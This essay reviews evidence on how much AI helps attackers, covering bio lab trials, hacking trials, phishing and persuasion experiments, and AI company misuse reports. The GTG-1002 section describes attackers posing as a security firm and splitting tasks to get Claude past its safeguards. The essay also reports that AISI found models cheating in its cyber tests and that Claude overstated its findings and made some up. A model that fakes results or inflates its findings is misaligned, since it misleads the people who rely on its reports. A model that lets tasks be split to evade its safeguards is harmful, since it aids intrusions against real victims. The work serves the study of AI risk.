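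Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a gain of roughly 12 percentage points that made it about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio, and the two accuracy figures are consistent with 4.16 being one too. The gain is still large, since even an odds ratio of 2.63, the lower end of the interval, would raise accuracy from 5% to about 12%.

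The ten people who alternated did so on a fixed schedule, not at random. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but a fixed schedule could bias the results if, for instance, harder questions fell more often in one condition. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the effect was large and people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task for which everyone had received the key paper, so they had less need for AI to find the method.

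Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that have expert scores. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while virologists with only the internet scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and some might have done better with more time.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone got 49% and novices with AI got 25%. Novices with AI clearly beat the best model on only one question set, Humanity's Last Exam, and that result is doubtful because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online. Where a model does better alone, the person using it is a hindrance, at least on questions that can be answered at a keyboard.

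Anthropic runs similar written trials before it releases models. Zhang and colleagues note that trials with novices contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic has since tested experts as well. Biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, with 33 such biologists, average scores were reportedly 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. With a baseline of 0.37 and a maximum score of 1, the ratio in the later trial couldn't exceed 2.7, so its lower value of about 1.7 doesn't mean that the newer model helps less.

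The experts' plans improved, but graders reportedly did not consider even the best of them fully workable.

### Why the bench results were smaller

Participants in both Zhang's and Hong's trials could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the gap between the results. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which also helps explain why earlier terrorist groups failed. The bench trial gives this explanation some support, because participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

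But the results for the individual tasks don't fit this explanation neatly. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, and more than half of the internet group managed that task too, even though it is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. AI did worst at assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Much of the failure therefore came from a lack of correct information, which a better model could supply.

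According to a later analysis described by Chan and colleagues, tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier, and current models can accurately guide a user through making a dangerous virus. If so, wrong information may no longer be much of an obstacle. That still would not show that a novice could follow the guidance, which is what a bench trial tests. Laboratory robots might also reduce the need for manual skill, though an attacker would need access to one. In three experiments, a robot running scripts written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly.

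Another difference is that experts write the benchmark questions and include the relevant technical terms. Zhang's novices could pass these questions straight to a model, whereas a novice whose cells have just died has to work out what matters and describe it. A photograph might help, but 40% of the AI group in the bench trial never uploaded one, at least to the OpenAI and Google models for which the team had records.

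Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow the cells successfully. They take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit from heavier use, and people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit.

Novices also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong. When Zhang's participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%, so AI improved their judgement a little but left them badly overconfident. Unnoticed errors matter more in a laboratory than on a written test, because a single one can waste a week and the novice may not be able to tell which step went wrong.

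This makes it hard to advise a novice how much to trust a model. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to AI did better, as expected on questions where the model alone outperforms the person. But the same deference would have hurt someone assembling DNA from a wrong sequence.

Finally, trials that score written plans measure something different from trials of laboratory work. A grader can give a plan 8 out of 10 if most of it is right, but an experiment with one fatal error produces nothing. Trials that score plans can therefore show large gains among people who would all still fail in the laboratory. They can also understate an improvement, since correcting a plan's only fatal error may add just a few marks.

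### Novices or experts

People disagree about whether novices are the right people to study. The main argument for studying them is that there are so many. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without biological training and 100,000 with it, and that one person in a million in either group would try to cause an epidemic. That makes 100 novice attackers, but only a 1 in 10 chance that there is a trained one. If AI raised each novice's chance of success from zero to 1 in 1,000, it would add 0.1 expected successes. Raising a trained attacker's chance from 10% to 30% would add 0.02.

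The conclusion reverses if AI raises the novice's chance to only 1 in 10,000, which adds 0.01. No feasible trial could distinguish these two cases from each other or from zero. A trial with novices can show that AI has made them dangerously capable, but by then the risk would already be very high.

Trials with experts could give an earlier warning. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should be able to use a new capability before novices can. OpenAI's 2024 trial is consistent with this, since the experts gained more than the students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Experts are also more likely to have the skills to carry out the rest of an attack, and the main suspect in the American anthrax letters was an expert. The assumption that trained and untrained people are equally likely to attack is only a guess, and a small difference in motivation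 among experts could matter a great deal.

Someone who can already do the work has less to gain. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed and help with problems, and think that people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices. This middle group deserves more attention because it is close to OpenAI's "novice" with a technical background and to the science graduate in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. About half of the participants in the bench trial studied biological subjects, so the trial is more relevant to those thresholds than one might expect from the word "novice", but most were still undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The trial provides almost no evidence about Anthropic's other threshold, which concerns a well-funded team with recent doctorates.

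Experts are harder to study because they vary so much. A trial could have each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and compare the two results. But experts who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task. METR adds that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when a task is new to science, and that research with such obvious potential for misuse needs closer oversight. It wants researchers to start piloting these trials now.

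### Volunteers and attackers

The bench participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. A determined attacker might work much longer than 156 hours and learn to use the models better. The rules also stopped participants from studying the tasks at home or asking other people for help, even on internet forums. An attacker with a plausible cover story could ask for that help.

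This suggests that the trial understates how often a determined person would succeed, but it does not necessarily understate uplift. More time and human advice would also help people without AI, and might replace some of what AI provides. If AI mainly saves time, an attacker with years gains less from it than a student with eight weeks. If it mainly helps people solve problems that would otherwise stop them, the trial may have ended too soon to show the benefit, since the AI group had got further through the steps.

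The volunteers also had advantages that an attacker would lack. Active Site gave them a working laboratory and the materials they needed, and the virus they made was harmless and is generally considered easier to build than influenza. They had no reason to hide what they were doing. An attacker would have to obtain everything without being noticed, and the trial didn't measure whether AI helps with that. According to METR, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

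A better trial would let both groups use everything a real attacker could use, except that only one group would have AI. This would make the baseline more realistic, but it would also make it harder to keep AI out of the control group. For example, a stranger who answers a participant's question on a forum might get the answer from a chatbot.

### With and without safeguards

Hong and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers to measure how much the models could help. Someone using the ordinary public version might get less help, unless they found a way around the safeguards. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, though the best open models may be less capable. Trials should therefore leave safeguards off to judge how dangerous a model could be, and keep them on to judge the product a company sells. A company that reports a small gain should say whether the safeguards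 were on.

The models in Zhang's study had at least some safeguards, since they occasionally refused to answer. According to the study's summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. According to the detailed account, however, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in what they wrote, which would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards. Some participants may also have asked only questions that no safeguard was meant to block. The finding shows that safeguards seldom got in the way of these tasks, but not how well they would stop someone who openly asked for a weapon.

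### Results that arrive late

The bench trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. METR notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial. The team gave the AI group access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. This was a sensible way to measure what people could do with the best available models, but the result cannot be attributed to any one model.

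Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial before every release. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. The trials would be used to estimate how much people's lab performance improves when a model's benchmark scores rise by a given amount. So far there has been only one large trial to compare with the benchmarks, which isn't enough to establish that relationship. The plan also depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a later trial finds that a model helps attackers more than expected, which they can't do for an open model that people have already downloaded.

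A controlled trial can cost less than one might expect. The bench trial cost $1.9 million, while METR's figure for developing LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark, is $2.9 million. The trial also took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR considers skilled staff the main shortage, and expects later trials to be quicker now that a team has worked out how to run one.

As of early October 2026, there seem to be no published bench trials of uplift with models released that year, and none with experts. In their September review, Chan and colleagues discuss Hong's trial as their bench evidence on novices and mention no later one. The best measurement of what AI adds at the bench therefore comes from novices using models more than a year old.

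## Controlled trials in hacking, fraud and persuasion

In the bench trial, a chatbot could explain how to grow cells, but the novice still had to grow them. On a computer, the model can do the work itself. When it is connected to tools such as a command line, it can try something, read the result and try again. This setup is called an agent. The user's skill may then no longer limit what they can do, because someone who could not follow a hacker's instructions can still start a program.

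Success is also easier to measure. Hacking researchers use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The player either finds it or doesn't, so nobody has to judge whether a plan would have worked.

### Hackers with and without AI

Few trials have compared people hacking with and without AI. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, which Meta ran to test its model Llama 3 405B. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with only ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model. With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts 6% fewer. Neither difference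 was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge with or without the model.

Everyone used the model second, so the design can't separate its effect from that of practice, which would make the model look better. On the other hand, some people were rushed in the second hour because they had meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. Giving half of them the model first would have balanced out the practice effect. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the model was so weak that it never broke into a computer in 85 attempts by itself.

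The best evidence on people using newer models comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It appears to be the only sizeable randomised trial of hacking uplift published so far. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

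The participants attempted three complete attacks. Almost nobody finished the two harder ones, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate for the easiest one by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant, and dividing 157 people by both skill and access to AI leaves small groups. If, for example, 38% of 40 novices with AI and 20% of 40 novices without it succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gap would run from just below zero to about 37 points.

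Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. This kind of help could produce more attackers if most beginners give up early, but it adds little if the main obstacle comes later, as it did in the harder attacks here.

Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured roughly the help the public could get from these products, whereas Hong's biology trial had the safety classifiers switched off.

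A larger set of results suggests that experts gain more than novices. Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking challenges, held a three-day contest in which some teams used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 of these teams with 958 that had no AI, and reports that the AI teams completed significantly more challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it.

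The teams chose whether to enter with an agent, so those with AI may have differed in other ways, and the company that ran the contest also did the analysis. RAND's trial is better evidence on novices because it was randomised. Both findings could still be true, since novices may gain most on easy tasks, where they lack basic knowledge, and experts on hard ones, where someone has to notice that the agent has gone wrong.

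### When the user is the bottleneck

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't measure uplift. The researchers also tested AI working alone on the same challenges, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. The best of 12 combinations of model and agent software scored 4,900 points out of 7,700, enough for second place in the contest, and cost about $96 to run. Choosing the best of 12 after the fact somewhat overstates the agents' ability.

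The people using the assistant often gave it too little information, and some kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. Tang and colleagues conclude that the users were often the bottleneck. The participants instead complained about the AI's flawed reasoning and refusals, and they trusted AI less after the contest, though the agents didn't run into the same problems. Asking users how much a model helped them is therefore a poor way to measure uplift.

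In RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges from the human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had almost never solved the harder ones, even with a chatbot and eight hours to work.

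RAND published the human results on 28 May 2026 and the agent results four weeks later. The first report was accurate about chatbots in 2025 but already out of date as a guide to what a novice could do.

The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the follow-up doesn't directly show that novices could do the same. Their instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, but they stepped in when a process got stuck, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. They also saw one model use progress that another had left behind, so not every run started from scratch. The obvious next step is a trial that gives novices an agent. It might show an uplift close to 100 percentage points on the harder attacks, because almost everyone failed those without an agent.

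Reusing the same challenges made RAND's comparison possible. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had experience with such trials, and describes standard task libraries as one emerging solution to the trials' methodological problems.

An attacker who succeeds with an agent may not have learned anything. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, examined six years of records from student hacking competitions and argue that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. In 2026, the median time to a first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. The lack of skill hardly matters to an attacker while the agent is available. But if the AI company bans the account, the attacker loses most of the uplift, which they would have kept if they had learned the skill from a chatbot.

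### The 32-step attack

AISI tests how far models can get without a person. In one of its simulations, *The Last Ones*, a model tries to take over a corporate network, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

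In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to say much about the difference between 3 and 6. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by 3 or more about 13% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so the newer version probably is better than the older one.

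These success rates also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the two simulations and found that performance rose with more computing without reaching a plateau. An attacker with more money might therefore do better than 3 in 10. The rates could also be too high, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

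The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

Leaving defenders out of a test matters more when the attack is long. If each of 32 steps had an independent 2% chance of alerting a defender, the attacker would go unnoticed about 52% of the time. At 5% per step, that falls to 19%. Defenders can also make repeated attempts less useful. A model that succeeds three times in ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries, but a real company that notices the first try may fix the weakness before the second.

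Researchers have begun to add defenders to their simulations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time in simulations without any defence. When AI defenders joined, the outcome depended mainly on the quality of monitoring. In one scenario, a small model that an organisation could run on its own computers detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took about two hours. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also found that AI attackers left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied greatly between runs. AISI has said it will build simulations with active defences, but its list of published posts included no results from one as of late October 2026.

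### What a model can do and what it adds

Uplift depends on the attacker, so it can't be read directly from a model's success rate working alone. Suppose an agent can complete an attack on its own 30% of the time. A novice who would otherwise have no chance gains up to 30 percentage points. A government hacking team that already succeeds 90% of the time may not raise its success rate at all, but if the agent saves two days of work per attack, the team can attack more targets.

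The novice's 30 points are an upper limit because the agent's test leaves out several steps of a real attack. The novice would also have to get hold of the model, get past its safeguards, reach the target's network and do something useful with what the agent finds there. Uplift for experts, though, could be larger than the agent's own score suggests, because a good hacker and an agent together may succeed where neither would alone.

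Restricting access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can keep its abilities from giving attackers uplift, at least for a while. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the lag stays this short, restricting access gives defenders about half a year to prepare.

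### Phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Two experiments sent different kinds of email to volunteers and counted who clicked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared GPT-4's emails with human-designed emails that followed a set of principles called the V-Triad. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails personalised with information that an AI tool had looked up online about each recipient. The tool found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases.

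| Share of recipients who clicked | 2023 (112 people) | 2024 (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam emails | 19–28% | 12% |
| Emails by AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| Emails by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Emails by AI with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

AI seems to have caught up with the experts in a year, but the second experiment was too small to show that they are equally good. If it divided its 101 people evenly, about 25 received each kind of email, and the result would be compatible with AI emails being up to about 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts'. The 42-point lead of AI emails over existing scams is much too large to be chance.

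The uplift depends on what the criminal would have sent otherwise. Someone who would have copied an old scam gains 42 points, while an expert gains nothing. Neither experiment reported how well phishing emails written by ordinary people without AI work, which is the baseline for a novice. Both also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

Meta used an AI model as the victim instead of human volunteers. Wan and colleagues compared the AI judge's scores for how persuasive the attempts sounded with those of four people on a small sample, and found close agreement. This doesn't show that anyone would have fallen for the attempts.

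### Debaters and canvassers

Better evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral instead.

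The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
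| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it, even though that training had not significantly improved them. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when they were being misled, which suggests that a fraudster loses little by lying, at least in a single conversation.

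In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and they may do better in person.

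When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This is a serious limitation for a political campaign, but it matters less for fraud, because the victim needs to stay convinced only until the money arrives.

These experiments compare AI with people, rather than comparing people who use AI with people who work alone. They still indicate uplift if a fraudster would hand the whole conversation to the AI. In that case, a fraudster who is no more persuasive than an ordinary online worker would gain about 8 points on this scale, and one as persuasive as a champion debater would gain about 5. But persuading someone to give part of a £1 bonus to a famous charity is far easier than persuading them to send their savings to a stranger, and people probably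 become more suspicious as the sum grows. The experiments can't show how much of the AI's advantage would remain in a real fraud.

### From clicks to losses

Click rates can understate the harm AI does. Without AI, a criminal has to choose between sending many generic emails and writing a few personalised ones. Suppose an expert can write 20 personalised emails a day. At a 54% click rate, the expert gets about 11 clicks. Using AI to send 1,000 equally good emails would get 540, but an experiment that compares only click rates would show no uplift for the expert. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a shortage of workers has historically limited scams.

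Click rates can also overstate the harm, because a click doesn't steal anything. A gang that breaks into bank accounts still has to move the money without the bank stopping it, so the number of thefts depends on whichever step is more limited:

$$\text{thefts} = \min(\text{accounts the gang breaks into},\ \text{accounts it can empty})$$

Suppose a gang sends 1,000 emails a week, one click in 20 gives it access to an account, and it can empty at most ten accounts a week. Raising the click rate from 12% to 54% increases the accounts it breaks into each week from 6 to 27, but thefts rise only from 6 to 10. If the gang could empty only five accounts a week, thefts would stay at five.

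This limit may not last. A gang with more accounts than it can empty can empty the richest ones first, sell the rest to other criminals, or recruit more people to move the money. Losses could therefore rise even if the number of thefts stayed the same at first.

An attacker trying to get into a company's network may need only one employee to click. If the attacker emails ten employees and they decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 72% at a 12% click rate and more than 99% at a 54% click rate. A better email helps much more when the attacker needs one particular person to click, because the chance then rises from 12% to 54%.

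Donations have a similar problem as a measure of fraud. If a gang already has more willing victims than it can collect money from, a more persuasive chatbot adds little until the gang finds another way to collect. To judge whether better scam messages will increase theft, police should therefore find out how many stolen accounts gangs already leave unused.

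## What AI companies' records of banned accounts show

AI companies scan conversations for abuse, investigate suspicious users and ban them, and OpenAI has published reports on such cases since 2024. These records show some of what criminals and spies do with AI when they choose the task themselves, which controlled trials can't show because their volunteers mean no harm. But the records lack a comparison group, because nobody observed the same attackers working without AI.

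### The 832 accounts

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify what the user was doing. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

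Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. These figures cover what people asked Claude to do, which may differ from what they did. Someone who wrote malware with Claude could have broken into a network by hand or with another company's model.

### A risk score that adds

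Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | 0–35 | how clear the intent is, how skilled the user seems, outside intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
| Model's contribution | 0–35 | how far the model could enable the harm, and how much the user's interface lets it automate |
| Impact | 0–30 | actual or potential consequences |

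Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, as Singer did with capability and intent. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because when factors are multiplied, a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero, even in a dangerous case. In their first example, an inexperienced user playing with a programming agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself, so the score for intent is zero. In their second, an openly malicious user builds working malware, but nobody has evidence that he used it on anyone, so the score for impact is zero even though this is when the company most wants to catch him.

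These are good reasons to consider both cases, but they don't rule out multiplication. The second example goes wrong because it uses zero for an unknown value. An analyst could instead estimate the chance that the malware will be used, and the product would stay above zero.

Adding the parts together also hides differences that matter for uplift. A skilled and determined attacker who got little help from Claude might score 35 + 5 + 10, while a beginner with no clear intent who got a lot of help might score 5 + 35 + 10. Both total 50. That may not matter to an investigator deciding whose account to open first, but Anthropic also uses the total to describe how much AI helps attackers, and only the middle part comes close to measuring that.

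Even that part has no baseline, since it rates what the model could contribute without comparing it to what the user could have done with a search engine and ordinary hacking software. The study states a different limit, that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### From 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but they concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

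That concession could explain a lot. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use the model in each half-year, that 300 of them are serious, and that only the company's ability to catch the serious ones changes:

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers caught | 60 of 300 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Minor attackers caught | 140 of 700 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Serious share of those caught | 30% | 52% |

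The invented numbers produce an increase about as large as the real one, even though the attackers haven't changed. Choosing accounts because their records are detailed could have the same effect if investigators wrote fuller records of serious cases as the year went on.

Better models could also raise the scores. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so a request that received few points for the model's contribution in April 2025 might have received more in February 2026. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the models rather than their users.

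The best evidence for a change in behaviour is a shift in what people asked for. Requests for help discovering accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%. Attackers seem to have moved somewhat from preparing attacks to running them. But the study calls the shift subtle, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves. These changes seem too small to explain why the share of riskier accounts rose from a third to more than half.

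The cutoff between low and medium may also exaggerate the change. If scores out of 100 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would move the share above the cutoff from 33.5% to 56.1%.

### Does skill still matter?

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between the technical skill grade and the rest of the score. They removed the skill grade from the total first, so as not to compare it with itself. Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). They conclude that an attacker's skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model gives.

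If AI had narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers in this way, skill should have mattered more before AI, but the study has no earlier correlation for comparison. The remaining score also doesn't measure uplift, because it still includes clear intent and attempts to avoid detection.

The skill grades are another weak point, because Claude assigned them based on each user's prompts and tools. A skilled hacker in a hurry may write careless prompts, and a beginner may paste in prompts written by an expert. Such errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in the grades were error, the true correlation would be about 0.4. The study reports no check of Claude's grades against those of human experts. It found that dropping the skill grade barely changes the ranking of accounts, so errors in that grade can't have distorted the ranking much, but errors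 in the other parts of the ranking could have.

The study's most confident finding about dangerous users is that no technique marked out high-risk accounts better than moving through a victim's network. Guru and colleagues found that the 54 accounts that used Claude for this scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. This finding has a similar problem, because the score awards points for actual and potential harm, and someone already inside a network is closer to doing harm. The way the score is defined should therefore almost guarantee that these accounts score higher. The technique is still a useful warning sign for investigators.

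### The GTG-1002 campaign

One account holder in the study scored the full 100. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group it called GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

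The group had built a system around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary open-source security tools. The group posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences, and divided the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Copies of Claude then searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, explored the networks and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

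The case became famous for the figure that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but the share depends on what one counts. Anthropic puts the humans' share at 10 to 20% of the total effort, but in its example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes, which is closer to 4% of the time. Neither figure measures how important the work was. A person who picks the target and decides whether to attack can't hand over much more without giving up control of the operation.

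Claude also frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors may have used up some of the time the automation saved, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much.

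The report names no victims and contains none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that other security teams use to look for the same attackers in their own records. There can be good reasons to leave both out, since victims may want privacy and an investigation may be continuing. But readers then have to take the AI company's word for the number of intrusions, the Chinese sponsorship and the share of the work that AI did. The certification company AI CERTs mentions researchers who urged caution because there had been so little independent validation.

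Anthropic also had to correct a detail in its announcement of 13 November 2025, where it said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. This mistake in the announcement doesn't discredit the investigation, but it does show how a striking number can reach the public before anyone outside the company can check it.

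Even if every claim in Anthropic's report is right, the uplift is unknown, because nobody knows how many targets the group would have got into without Claude. If "a handful" means five, it got into about one in six with Claude. The state-backed team presumably already had competent hackers, so AI probably let it attack more targets at once rather than reach targets it couldn't have attacked before. Anthropic also argues that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because the same report describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

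The later study makes better use of the case. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was dangerous because it linked the techniques into an attack that ran with little supervision, which a list of techniques doesn't show. Part of the gap in scores may also exist because Anthropic had spent days establishing what GTG-1002 did to its victims and probably knew much less about the consequences of a typical banned account's activity.

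### A lone hacktivist with 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has stronger evidence about small groups. It describes a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable website that exposed people connected with a political movement. The site combined data from these break-ins with tens of millions of rows from older leaks.

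The company defines uplift in this report as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. An experiment would use a similar definition, but the investigators have to imagine what the attackers would have done without AI. They judge that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. This is plausible, because in RAND's tests an agent solved practice attacks that people with a chatbot almost never finished. But nobody tested what this hacktivist could do alone, though historical records could show whether past attackers needed that many skilled operators.

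Anthropic warns that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. Several of the most serious break-ins in the report came from operations in which a human directed every step, so more AI autonomy does not always make an attack worse.

The case of a Russian-speaking espionage group is easier to check than GTG-1002. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic's identification of the group fits earlier public reporting, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods of attack in July 2026. The September report also includes technical traces. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but not necessarily the claim about what AI contributed.

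### Google's AI-written exploit

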